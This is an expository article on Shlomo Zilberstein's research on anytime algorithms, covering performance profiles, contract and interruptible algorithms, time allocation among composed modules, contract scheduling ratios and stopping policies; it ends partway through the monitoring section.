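# Shlomo Zilberstein on Anytime Algorithms and Bounded Rationality

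## What an anytime algorithm is and how its performance is described

Working out the best action can take so long that the action loses its value. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of a chess program that will eventually choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

An anytime algorithm produces a result that improves with more computation time, so the system using it can take a rough answer now or wait for a better one. The decision about how long to run it depends on how good the result is likely to be after a given time and how much a late answer is worth. Shlomo Zilberstein, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has worked on this decision since the early 1990s.

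Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and behind it someone puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot must recognize each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. For this kind of task, Dean and Boddy write, having the right answer too late "is tantamount to not having it at all". The longer the robot analyses the image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies because objects bunch together or the belt speeds up. A classifier that always takes two seconds returns no answer when only one second is available, and it can't use the extra time to improve its answer when there are five.

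### Where the idea came from

Zilberstein did not invent anytime algorithms, and the concern behind them is much older than his work. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, objected to an economic theory in which agents had unlimited information and computing ability. He proposed satisficing instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, this means considering options until one reaches an aspiration level set beforehand, as a seller might take the first offer above a certain price.

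The statistician I. J. Good kept maximization as the goal but defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Simon came close to this idea in 1958, when he described the real problem as finding "the least-cost or best-return decision, net of computational costs". Neither man left a general method for building a machine that maximizes in this way, and the best definition of bounded rationality is still disputed.

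Two groups developed a method at almost the same time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, at Brown University, coined the term "anytime algorithm" in their 1988 paper. Eric Horvitz, at Stanford, was working on medical decision systems and developed what he called flexible computation. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, starts from belief networks, which are graphs of the probabilistic links between things such as diseases and symptoms. Exact inference in such a network can take time exponential in its size. The delay may do enough harm that a crude approximation has the higher expected value, even though it is known to be suboptimal. Someone who strictly maximizes expected utility then has reason to prefer the approximation. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, call the two models "essentially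 identical".

Zilberstein began working on anytime algorithms as a doctoral student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Dean and Boddy had considered how to divide processor time among several decisions, assuming that a robot's responses were independent of each other. Zilberstein's 1993 dissertation studied systems in which one anytime algorithm works on the output of another. *Operational Rationality through Compilation of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1995) summarizes the dissertation. The main idea is compilation, which means working out in advance how to divide any total running time among the component algorithms.

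### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Dean and Boddy set three requirements for an anytime algorithm. A system must be able to suspend and resume it with negligible overhead, it must return some answer whenever the system stops it, and its answers must improve with time in a well-behaved way. Many familiar methods meet these requirements. For example, a Taylor series approximates a function by adding smaller and smaller terms, and the running total is usable after any term.

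The second requirement turned out to be too strict. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms. A system can stop an interruptible algorithm without warning and still get a usable result. A contract algorithm needs its running time as an input and may return nothing if it stops sooner.

Iterative deepening, a standard method in game-playing programs, is interruptible once its first pass is over. The program searches all lines of play one move deep, then starts again at two moves, then three. If time runs out during the seventh pass, the program plays the best move from the sixth. Richard Korf's RTA* (real-time A*), by contrast, first converts its time allowance into a search horizon, as Russell and Zilberstein describe it, and then searches to that horizon before choosing a move. A larger allowance permits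 a deeper search and usually leads to a better move. But if stopped halfway through, the program may have examined some of its options to full depth and others not at all, and so have no sound basis for choosing.

The quality of a contract algorithm's result therefore rises with the time *allotted*, which may differ from the time elapsed. If RTA* does well when allotted ten seconds, that gives no information about the quality of its result ten seconds into a twenty-second run.

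Contract algorithms are less convenient than interruptible ones but still worth using, mainly because they are easier to build, as Zilberstein (1994) explains in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, and because a general construction turns any contract algorithm into an interruptible one that takes a constant factor more time. A contract algorithm is enough when the value of an answer at each future moment is predictable. Zilberstein gives intensive care, stock trading and highway driving as examples where that value is not predictable.

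### What "better" means

Anytime algorithms need a graded measure of quality, not just the correct-or-incorrect judgment used for ordinary algorithms, and Zilberstein's 1994 paper gives three. Certainty is the degree of confidence that the result is correct, which the conveyor-belt robot gains by looking longer. Accuracy is closeness to the exact answer, usually expressed as a guaranteed limit on the error, as with the Taylor series. Specificity is the level of detail in a result that is correct throughout, as when a diagnosis narrows over time from a faulty subsystem to a faulty part. Zilberstein considered using one universal measure, which would make control simpler, but decided against it because algorithms approach the exact result in such different ways. A score of 0.9 for certainty therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.9 for specificity.

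Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, a survey for *AI Magazine*, lists seven properties that a designer would like an anytime algorithm to have:

- Measurable quality: it is possible to determine precisely how good an approximate result is.
- Recognizable quality: it is possible to do so cheaply, while the algorithm is running.
- Monotonicity: quality never falls as running time or the quality of the input goes up.
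- Consistency: quality correlates closely enough with time and input quality to be predictable.
- Diminishing returns: the large improvements come early.
- Interruptibility: the algorithm gives some answer whenever it stops.
- Preemptibility: a system can suspend the algorithm and resume it with little overhead.

Contract algorithms lack the sixth property, so the list describes what is desirable in an anytime algorithm, not what is required. The first two properties look almost alike, but the difference between them causes much of the difficulty in controlling these algorithms.

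Take the travelling-salesman problem: find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The length of the current tour is easy to read off at any moment. But Hansen and Zilberstein point out that the shortest possible tour might be 100 in one instance and 250 in another. A tour of length 260 is close to perfect in the second case and dreadful in the first. The usual measure is therefore the approximation ratio,

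$$\frac{\text{cost of the approximate solution}}{\text{cost of the optimal solution}},$$

which comes to 1.04 and 2.6 for the two tours. An experimenter can compute this ratio afterwards, by solving the instance exactly. During the run nobody can, since the denominator is the very thing the algorithm is looking for. The quality is measurable but not recognizable.

Even when the length of the best tour is unknown, it is fixed for a given instance, so a shorter tour always has a better ratio, and a program can guarantee monotonicity by keeping the best tour so far. But the program cannot determine how much improvement is still possible, and the decision to stop depends on that. It may be able to prove a bound, such as that its tour is at most 20 per cent longer than the best one, without knowing the true gap. Hansen and Zilberstein note that Horvitz used an error bound like this as his quality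 measure for belief networks. The bound may be loose, in which case the system keeps working on a problem it has already solved. For an algorithm that produces an abstract plan, there may be no bound to compute, because the plan's quality depends on how much the robot will have to improvise when it fills in the details.

### Performance profiles

A performance profile describes the quality of an algorithm's result as a function of its computation time. Dean and Boddy introduced the term, and their 1988 paper sketches several shapes. The profile of a conventional algorithm is a single step, with zero quality until the algorithm finishes at time $\tau$ and constant quality from then on. Other profiles rise in a straight line, with or without a ceiling. Diminishing returns, where the slope of the curve never increases, is the most important shape in the later theory.

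The simplest version is the expected performance profile, $Q(t)$, the average quality after running for time $t$. Zilberstein's 1994 paper uses the curve

$$Q(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

as an example, where $\lambda$ sets the speed of improvement. With $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, quality reaches 0.39 after one second, 0.63 after two, 0.86 after four and 0.98 after eight. The last four seconds buy about as much as the first quarter of a second did.

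The average quality at a given time can mislead. If a planner has solved half its problems perfectly after five seconds and made no progress on the rest, then $Q(5) = 0.5$, a quality that no run produced. A probabilistic performance profile keeps the whole distribution, $\Pr(q_j \mid t)$, the probability of a result of quality $q_j$ after time $t$. One can compute the expected profile from it as $Q(t) = \sum_j q_j \Pr(q_j \mid t)$, but cannot recover the distribution from the average.

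Many algorithms work on the output of other algorithms, and their results are worse when that input is poor. A conditional performance profile, $\Pr(q_{out} \mid q_{in}, t)$, therefore gives the probability of each output quality for a given input quality and run time. Plotting the expected output quality against time gives a family of curves, one for each level of input quality. A path planner might have one curve for a sharp map from the vision system and a lower one for a blurred map.

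These profiles all serve to make predictions before the algorithm starts. Once it is running there is fresh evidence, and Hansen and Zilberstein define a dynamic performance profile to use it:

$$\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t),$$

the probability of reaching quality $q_j$ by continuing for a further $\Delta t$, when the current solution has quality $q_i$. The formula resembles the conditional profile, but $q_{in}$ describes what went into the algorithm at the start, and $q_i$ describes what it has produced so far. The dynamic profile rests on a Markov assumption, which here means that the current quality contains all the information relevant to further progress. A run that reached 0.8 quickly and a run that has been stuck at 0.8 for a minute get the same forecast. Hansen and Zilberstein think that the assumption usually does well enough, particularly when quality is easy to determine at run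 time. When it isn't, the system must put an estimate in the place of $q_i$, and the forecast can be no better than the estimate.

### How to build a profile, and what it hides

One can sometimes derive a simple algorithm's profile by analysis, but usually one has to run the algorithm many times and measure the results. Zilberstein's survey does this for a randomized travelling-salesman algorithm, which starts from some tour and repeatedly swaps two of its edges for two others whenever that makes the tour shorter. He ran it on many randomly generated instances with 50 cities and plotted the quality of the tour at each running time. These points form the quality map, and averaging the quality at each time gives the expected profile.

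Grass and Zilberstein (1995), in *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools*, automated the procedure. The programmer supplies the algorithm, a function that scores its output and a generator of random problems. The software first solves a few problems to estimate how long a complete run takes, and so how large a table it needs. It then generates many more problems, runs the algorithm on each in small slices of time, and records the score after every slice. For an anytime version of quicksort, a standard sorting method, they ran 200 trials on lists of 200 numbers. A list's score was the percentage of neighbouring pairs in the right order, so a shuffled list starts at about 50 and a sorted one scores 100. The result was a 20-by-20 table of counts in which each column gives the distribution of quality at one running time.

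A conditional profile needs a separate round of trials for every level of input quality. Grass and Zilberstein ran such trials for a greedy scheduling algorithm that picks jobs from a sorted list, using lists whose sorting quality scored 50, 70, 90, 95, 97 and 99. Poorly sorted lists gave a much wider spread of results than well-sorted ones, so bad input also made the algorithm harder to predict.

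These numbers hold only for the kind of problems that the generator produced. A profile built from random 50-city instances does not predict performance on 500 cities, and it may be a poor predictor for 50 real towns along a coast. Grass and Zilberstein therefore ask for a generator whose problems resemble those of the real application, which requires the programmer to know what those will be. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018) point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that building a profile often takes more than a thousand solved instances, which can mean days or weeks of computing for complex problems. Each instance has to run to completion, which may be infeasible for the intractable problems that make anytime algorithms attractive. Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system requires a new profile.

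Their other two complaints concern accuracy. A profile averages over many instances, so it may fit the one at hand badly. A dynamic profile partly fixes this by correcting its forecast as results come in. The instances also come from a predicted distribution rather than the true one, which is a worse fault because a profile built from the wrong kind of problem looks the same as a good one.

### What a result is worth at a given time

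A profile gives the quality to expect at each moment, and leaves open whether the quality is worth the wait. For that the system needs a time-dependent utility function, $U(q,t)$, the value of a result of quality $q$ delivered at time $t$. A deadline at time $d$ is the special case of a sudden drop:

$$U(q,t) = \begin{cases} V(q) & \text{if } t \le d \\ 0 & \text{if } t > d \end{cases}$$

where $V(q)$ is what the result is worth on time. The conveyor belt imposes a deadline of this kind. In most situations the loss is more gradual: a delivery robot that plans its route for an extra minute arrives a minute later, and the parcel is still worth having.

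It is often possible to split the function in two,

$$U(q,t) = U_I(q) - U_C(t),$$

with $U_I$ for the intrinsic value of the result and $U_C$ for the cost of time. Utility functions of this form are "time-separable". The idea goes back to Horvitz, who distinguished the value of an answer from the cost of the inference that produced it. A deadline fits the form only awkwardly. The subtraction takes the same amount from a good answer as from a poor one, whereas missing a deadline wipes out whatever the answer was worth. To get the same behaviour, the designer has to let $U_C$ jump at time $d$ to more than any answer could be worth.

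The utility function comes from outside the algorithm and can't be learned from trial runs. In their experiments, Svegliato and colleagues used $U(q,t) = \alpha q - e^{\beta t}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight given to quality and $\beta$ is the urgency. They chose both values so that the best policy was neither to stop at once nor to run to the end. That is reasonable for comparing control methods, but someone building a real robot has to get $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the robot's task.

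The utility of a result may depend on more than its quality and the time taken to produce it. The general form in Zilberstein's 1994 paper is $U(S,t,q)$, where $S$ is the state of the world, $t$ is time and $q$ is quality. In chess, the position doesn't change while the program thinks, so $S$ can be left out. In an intensive care unit, the patient's condition can change the value of a diagnosis from one minute to the next, and a function of time alone can't capture that.

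## Combining anytime algorithms into a larger system

A hospital system that diagnoses a patient and then chooses a treatment could use an anytime algorithm for each job. Even if both algorithms are interruptible, the whole system isn't, because if it is stopped during the diagnosis, it has no treatment to return. A longer diagnosis gives the treatment planner better input but less time to use it, so the system also has to decide how to divide its time between the two algorithms.

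Zilberstein calls this division of time the composition problem. One of his examples is a speech recognizer that classifies the speaker's gender and accent, proposes several possible utterances, and then checks each for syntax and meaning. Programmers of conventional real-time systems tune such components by hand to fit the deadline, and this may not produce a working system. With anytime components, they can write the parts first and leave the timing to a compiler.

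Russell and Zilberstein proposed a two-step solution in 1991 and returned to the problem in a journal article, *Optimal Composition of Real-Time Systems* (1996). First, a compiler finds the best way to divide any total running time among the components, which produces a contract algorithm. A general construction then makes the contract algorithm interruptible but slower.

### Dividing time between two modules

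Suppose that two algorithms run in sequence for a total of $t$ seconds, and that the first gets $x$ of them. Zilberstein gives both the exponential profile from the previous section, with speeds $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assumes that the quality of the output is the sum of the two qualities:

$$Q(x) = \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_1 x}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_2 (t-x)}\right)$$

At the best split, moving a moment of time from one module to the other gains nothing, so the two curves have the same slope:

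$$\lambda_1 e^{-\lambda_1 x} = \lambda_2 e^{-\lambda_2 (t-x)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{\ln\lambda_1 - \ln\lambda_2 + \lambda_2 t}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

With $\lambda_1 = 2$, $\lambda_2 = 0.25$ and four seconds in total, the first module should run for about 1.37 seconds and the second for 2.63. Total quality is then about 1.417, compared with 1.375 for an even split. The first module improves much faster, but it gets only about a third of the time because running it longer would add little quality.

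For runs shorter than about 1.04 seconds, the formula gives the first module more time than is available, and the best feasible choice is to give that module all of it. The hospital would then make a diagnosis and provide no treatment. This happens because the formula adds the two qualities, which counts a diagnosis as valuable even if nobody acts on it. In their conference tutorial *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning*, Greenwald and Zilberstein (2003) instead multiply the probability that the diagnosis is correct by the probability that the treatment then works. If the exponential curves above are multiplied, the best split of a one-second run is about 0.41 seconds for diagnosis and 0.59 for treatment. A compiler therefore needs to know how the quality of one module's result affects the next, which a conditional performance profile records.

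The example also shows why compilation produces a contract algorithm. Under the additive rule, the first module should stop after 1.15 seconds if the total time is two seconds, and after 1.37 if it is four. The best plan for a long run isn't a continuation of the best plan for a short one, so the system needs the total time before it starts.

### Compiling larger programs

Zilberstein's compiler handles programs that consist of nested functions without side effects, such as $A(B(x), C(D(y)))$. For each total time, it looks for the best way to divide that time among the components, and it inserts the code that runs each one for its share. Trying every allocation soon becomes impractical, since there are more than four trillion ways to divide 100 units of time among ten components.

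Zilberstein proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the program. His proof starts from a known hard problem, the partially ordered knapsack, in which one packs the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit and may include some items only if certain others go in too. Similarly, running time is limited, and a component is useful only if the components that supply its input have run. The problem is NP-complete "in the strong sense", meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small, so measuring time in coarser units doesn't remove the difficulty.

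Local compilation avoids the global search by working upwards from the inputs. In the program $E(D(A(x), B(y)), C(z))$, the compiler first considers only $D$ and its two inputs. For each total time, it finds the best way to divide that time among $A$, $B$ and $D$, and records the resulting quality. It then treats these three as a single module with one profile, and repeats the process for $E$, this combined module and $C$. When profiles are stored as tables of fixed size, each step takes constant time, so the total work grows linearly with the size of the program.

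The method is efficient only if the number of inputs to each module has a fixed limit. The number of ways to divide $T$ units of time among a module and its $b$ inputs grows roughly as $T^b$, so even one module with fifty inputs would bring back the original combinatorial explosion.

For the result to be optimal, better input must also lead to better output, a condition Zilberstein calls input monotonicity. For each amount of time, local compilation keeps the best result that $D$ can produce and discards the alternatives. If $E$ sometimes produced better output from worse input, one of the discarded results might have led to a better final output.

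Input monotonicity is enough when the profiles are deterministic. For probabilistic profiles, Greenwald and Zilberstein require input linearity, meaning that expected output quality is a straight-line function of input quality. Suppose $E$ produces nothing useful unless the input it gets from $D$ has a quality of at least 0.8. One way of running $D$ always yields 0.5, and another yields 0.9 half the time and zero otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45, so a compiler that compares averages chooses it, and $E$ fails every time. Zilberstein calls monotonicity "quite reasonable", and it usually is, but linearity is a much stronger assumption.

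Local compilation also needs the program to have a tree structure, in which each result goes to only one module. Zilberstein's counterexample is

$$F = E(D(B(A(x)), C(A(x)))).$$

Suppose $A$ cleans up a camera image, $B$ finds the road in it and $C$ finds obstacles. The system should clean the image once. Local compilation treats the two appearances of $A$ as separate jobs, counts the time for both and may give them different amounts of time. Deleting one copy doesn't solve the problem, because an extra second spent on $A$ helps both $B$ and $C$. The right amount of time for $A$ depends on both branches, so the compiler can't allocate time to either branch separately.

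Greenwald and Zilberstein list three approximate methods for such programs. Hill climbing starts from a complete allocation and keeps making changes that improve it. Conditioning is a two-level search that uses local compilation as a subroutine. Trading starts with separate copies of the shared component and shifts time between them until only one copy has any. These methods are fast, but none guarantees the best allocation.

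### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

The compiled system still returns nothing if it is stopped early. Russell and Zilberstein address this by running it repeatedly with contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and returning the result of the last completed contract when interrupted. An interruption is worst just before a contract ends, because the system has spent the time but doesn't yet have the result.

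| Contract in progress (seconds) | Ends at second | Longest contract completed before that | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In general, a contract of length $2^i$ ends at time $2^{i+1} - 1$, and the longest contract completed before then has length $2^{i-1}$. Dividing the first by the second gives $4 - 1/2^{i-1}$, which approaches four but never reaches it. If $\ell(t)$ is the length of the longest contract completed by time $t$, the acceleration ratio of a schedule is

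$$\sup_t \frac{t}{\ell(t)},$$

the least upper bound of this ratio over all interruption times after the first contract. For the doubling schedule it is four. At any such time $t$, the interruptible system's result is at least as good as the one the contract algorithm would have produced with an allowance of $t/4$. A processor four times as fast would make up the loss completely.

Zilberstein calls this "only a small, constant penalty". The penalty is a constant factor in time, but the loss of quality depends on the profile. On the curve $1 - e^{-t}$, a contract algorithm with four seconds reaches a quality of 0.98, while the theorem guarantees the interruptible version only 0.63. The schedule in the table does better at exactly four seconds, with 0.86, because it completed a two-second contract at second 3. At twenty seconds the guarantee is 0.99 and the loss hardly matters. The loss is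 also modest for a search whose running time grows tenfold with each extra level, since a search with a quarter of the time loses less than one level of depth. But if an algorithm needs five seconds to produce anything and the deadline is at second 10, the system has nothing to return, because the longest contract that the doubling schedule has completed by then is four seconds.

### Why no schedule beats four

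Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that on one processor no sequence of contract lengths gives a better ratio than doubling, so tripling the contracts or lengthening them more gently doesn't improve it. A more general argument in Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, gives a short proof.

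Let $S_k$ be the total length of the first $k$ contracts and $R$ the acceleration ratio. An interruption just before contract $k+2$ ends finds contract $k+1$ completed, and the length of that contract is $S_{k+1} - S_k$. Therefore

$$S_{k+2} \le R\,(S_{k+1} - S_k).$$

Write $P_k = S_{k+1}/S_k$ for the growth of the total at each step. Dividing the inequality by $S_{k+1}$ gives

$$P_{k+1} \le R\left(1 - \frac{1}{P_k}\right).$$

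If the growth factor ever fails to fall, so that $P_{k+1} \ge P_k$, one can replace $P_k$ by $P_{k+1}$ on the right and the inequality still holds. If it falls forever, it approaches a limit, and the limit satisfies the same inequality. Either way there is a number $c > 1$ with

$$R \ge \frac{c^2}{c-1} = 4 + \frac{(c-2)^2}{c-1} \ge 4.$$

The last expression equals four only at $c = 2$, which is doubling. A schedule that triples its contracts has a ratio of 4.5.

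The proof assumes that each run of the contract algorithm starts from scratch and uses all its allotted time. A program can do better if it reuses work from one run in the next or finishes early. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a depth-limited search often takes much less time than its worst-case bound.

More processors also help. With $m$ of them, Bernstein and colleagues assign contracts to the processors in rotation and make each contract $(m+1)^{1/m}$ times as long as the one before. They prove that the resulting ratio is the best possible:

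$$R^*_m = \frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This comes to 2.60 for two processors, 1.87 for four and 1.06 for a hundred. With enough processors, the difference between contract and interruptible algorithms almost disappears.

The system may also have to work on several problems without knowing which answer someone will ask for. For $n$ problems and $m$ processors, Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein (2003), in *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays*, found the best of the schedules that rotate through the problems with ever longer contracts. On one processor, its ratio is 6.75 for two problems and 28.5 for ten. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014) later proved, in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, that no less regular schedule can do better.

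The robots in the 2003 title face an equivalent problem. A robot on a long road must find a goal somewhere to its left or right, so it walks some distance one way, comes back, and goes farther the other way. Each trip corresponds to a contract. A schedule with acceleration ratio $r$ becomes a search that takes at most $1 + 2r$ times as long as walking straight to the goal. For $r = 4$ this gives nine, which was already known to be the best possible ratio for the robot.

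### Using a predicted interruption time

The factor of four protects against an interruption at the worst possible moment, but a system often has some information about when it will be interrupted. The 1999 paper also covers the case where the probability distribution over deadlines is known. The system then chooses each contract length based on the quality reached and the time elapsed so far. This maximizes average quality but gives no protection if the distribution is wrong.

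Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, keep the worst-case guarantee and add a prediction of the query time. Suppose a diagnostic system is predicted to receive a query in 60 minutes, before a scheduled operation. It can shift the doubling schedule so that a 30-minute contract ends exactly at minute 60, after contracts of 15 minutes, 7.5 minutes and so on. The ratio is two if the prediction is right and never exceeds four. A designer who accepts a worst-case ratio of 4.5 can instead make each contract three times as long as the one before. A 40-minute contract then ends at minute 60, and the ratio for a correct prediction falls to 1.5.

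If the surgeon is one minute early, the 30-minute contract is unfinished and the ratio jumps to 3.93. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) proved that every schedule with the ideal pair of ratios, two and four, is this fragile. Angelopoulos and Kamali's solution is to schedule the contract to finish before the operation is expected to start. If a 27-minute contract ends at minute 54, the ratio for an operation that starts on time rises to 2.22, but the contract will be finished even if the surgeon is up to six minutes early. This seems a much better trade-off for any real hospital.

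The 2024 paper also replaces the single predicted time with a probability distribution. A schedule can then keep the worst-case factor of four and achieve a ratio of $4\ln 2$, about 2.77, between the expected interruption time and the expected length of the longest completed contract. For some distributions, no schedule can do better. If the prediction is instead a list of $k$ possible times, the best guarantee is $2^{2-1/k}$, which is about 2.83 for two times and approaches four as the list grows.

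Infinitely many schedules have a worst-case ratio of four, because the doubling sequence can be shifted by any amount. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) presents two ways to choose among them. One compares each schedule with an ideal schedule over the whole range of prediction errors, and the other averages over the worst outcomes. In the paper's experiments, the chosen schedules outperformed both the one that aims exactly at the predicted time and the one that aims early.

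Angelopoulos and Simon (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, compute the best schedule for a predicted distribution when the designer accepts a worst-case ratio other than four. They also let the prediction change during the run. If a later interruption time has become likely by the time a contract ends, their method recomputes the rest of the schedule and keeps the original worst-case guarantee.

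### Two early applications

Zilberstein tested compilation on a simulated mobile robot with two modules. A vision module classified each position around the robot as free space or obstacle, and its quality was the probability of classifying a position correctly. A planner then found a rough path and refined it one segment at a time. The planner's quality was the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took. The robot treated the plan as advice, so it could set off with a path that was still vague in places.

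The planner took about 30 per cent of the time that a standard search needed and produced paths about 10 per cent longer than the shortest possible. That is a good trade when a robot has little time. But the result concerns only the planner, and would hold even if someone had divided the time between vision and planning by hand.

A better test of the second step comes from A. Pos, a master's student at the University of Twente, who applied the method to fault diagnosis in 1993. The running time of the standard diagnostic engine then was exponential in the number of components, so Pos used a simplified engine whose running time grew with the square of that number. His first module searched for conflicts, which are sets of components that must include at least one faulty component. The second module repeatedly chose a measurement, took it and updated the conflicts.

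Pos built the system both as a contract algorithm and, using Russell and Zilberstein's construction, as an interruptible one. The interruptible version was about two times slower, while the theoretical worst case is four. Lucky timing alone is an unlikely explanation, because the ratio for a doubling schedule is close to two at best, just after a contract ends (15/8 at second 15), and then climbs towards four. Contracts that finished early would explain the result more easily, and Pos's first module was a breadth-first search, whose running time is hard to predict.

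## Deciding when to stop thinking and act

Compilation determines how to divide any total running time, but the system still has to choose the total. It can set this total before it starts, which *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* calls fixed allocation, or it can use monitoring, where it checks its progress as it runs and decides each time whether to continue.

### When a fixed time is enough

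Fixed allocation needs only a performance profile and a utility function. The best time to choose is the one with the highest expected utility:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i \Pr(q_i \mid t)\,U(q_i,t)$$

Suppose a result is worth $10(1-e^{-t})$ after $t$ seconds and each second reduces utility by 1. Extra computing adds value at the rate $10e^{-t}$, which falls to 1 when $t = \ln 10$, or about 2.3 seconds. The result is then worth 9, and subtracting 2.3 for the time leaves a utility of 6.7.

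Zilberstein proved in 1994 that checking cannot improve on a time chosen in this way if two conditions hold, a result he calls "rather trivial". The profile must be deterministic, so that a given running time always produces the same quality. Utility must also be predictable, meaning that the current state of the world is enough to work out what a result of any quality will be worth at any later time. The world needn't be predictable. Nobody can forecast the position of every car on a busy road, but if the value of a result depends only on traffic density, a forecast of the density is enough. Under these conditions, checking during the run gives the system no new information, so it has no reason to change the stopping time.

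Fixed allocation fails once the algorithm's progress is uncertain. Suppose the curve above is only an average, and each run produces nothing until it finds a perfect answer worth 10. If the waiting time is exponentially distributed with a mean of one second, the average value after $t$ seconds is still $10(1-e^{-t})$, so fixed allocation still stops at 2.3 seconds, with an average net value of 6.7. A tenth of its runs end with no answer, and most of the others keep computing after finding one. A system that can recognize the answer should wait for it. Its average net value is 9, which is 10 minus 1 for the average wait of one second.

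Uncertainty about the world, as in intensive care, has a similar effect and calls for an interruptible algorithm. But even a system built from contract algorithms can do some monitoring, because it can check the result each time a component finishes. If the diagnosis in the hospital example is better than expected, the system can give the treatment planner a different share of the remaining time, or change the total. To allow this, the compiler has to work out a separate profile for the part of the program that remains at each stage.

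### The value of a little more computing

Zilberstein's rule for interruptible algorithms is to continue for another short interval $\Delta t$ as long as the value of computation is positive. This is the expected change in utility from computing a little longer before acting. When the system can observe the current quality $q_i$, it can use the dynamic performance profile to calculate

$$\text{VOC} = \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)\,U(q_j, t+\Delta t) - U(q_i,t).$$

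The rule is "myopic" because it compares stopping now only with stopping one step later. On the smooth curve above, with a check every tenth of a second, it stops at 2.3 seconds. With a check every second, it stops at 2, because the third second would add 0.86 in value but subtract 1 for the time used. The net value is then 6.65 instead of 6.70, so checking less often loses little here. For the algorithm that finds its answer in one jump, the rule continues until the answer arrives and then stops, which is also correct.

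Zilberstein proved the rule optimal for separable utility functions, which subtract the cost of time from the value of the result. Suppose the next step would add no more value than it costs. If returns diminish and the marginal cost of time never falls, no later step will add more value or cost less than this one. Continuing therefore cannot increase utility, so the system should stop. The proof takes $\Delta t$ towards zero, which removes the small error caused by coarse steps.

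The proof also assumes that checking takes no time. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* makes this an explicit condition. The time can matter, because a system that makes ten checks a second, each taking 20 milliseconds of processor time, spends a fifth of its time on checks. The article also states diminishing returns in terms of quality, so that the better the current solution is, the less the next step should be expected to improve it.

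The rule stops too early when progress plateaus before a large improvement. Suppose an algorithm's result is worth 4 after one second, stays at 4 for two more seconds and then jumps to 10, while each second again reduces utility by 1. After the first second, running for another second would add nothing to the result and reduce utility by 1, so the rule stops with a utility of 3. Waiting until second 3 would have given a utility of 7.

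Plateaus are common in practice. Horvitz and John Breese found one in an algorithm for belief networks, where the expected improvement was flat at first but substantial after several steps. Horvitz's remedy was to look several steps ahead. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, write that real algorithms "rarely show smoothly diminishing returns". One of their examples is a motion planner that finds a different way round an obstacle, which sharply changes the quality of its path.

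The same mistake occurs when the cost of time falls. Suppose a robot must stop thinking now to catch a lift, and the next lift comes a minute later. Catching the first lift may be right, but if the robot misses it, it can think for the whole minute without further penalty. The one-step rule includes the penalty for missing the lift but leaves out the minute of thinking that follows.

### Working out a stopping policy in advance

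Hansen and Zilberstein (1996), in *Monitoring the Progress of Anytime Problem-Solving*, introduced a monitoring technique that takes account of both the variance in an algorithm's progress and the cost of checking on it. Their 2001 article treats the whole run as a sequence of decisions to stop or continue. If future progress depends only on the current quality, which is the Markov assumption behind the dynamic profile, dynamic programming gives the best policy. The value of having a solution of quality $q_i$ at time $t$ is

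$$V(q_i,t) = \max\left\{U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,t+\Delta t)\right\}.$$

The one-step rule has $U$ on the right-hand side where this formula has $V$, so it assumes the system will stop after the next step. Under this formula, the system can choose again at that point, based on the quality it has reached. The computation of $V$ starts from the latest possible time and works backwards.

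Suppose a robot's planner starts with a rough plan worth 2, which it may improve to an outline worth 3 and then to a finished plan worth 10. Each second, it has an even chance of moving up one level. Each second of planning also lowers the net value by 1, and the robot must act within three seconds. The table gives the best decision in each situation and its expected value, after deductions for any planning time still to come.

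| Seconds left | Rough plan | Outline | Finished plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | continue (3.75) | continue (7.38) | stop (10) |
| 2 | continue (2.75) | continue (6.75) | stop (10) |
| 1 | stop (2) | continue (5.50) | stop (10) |

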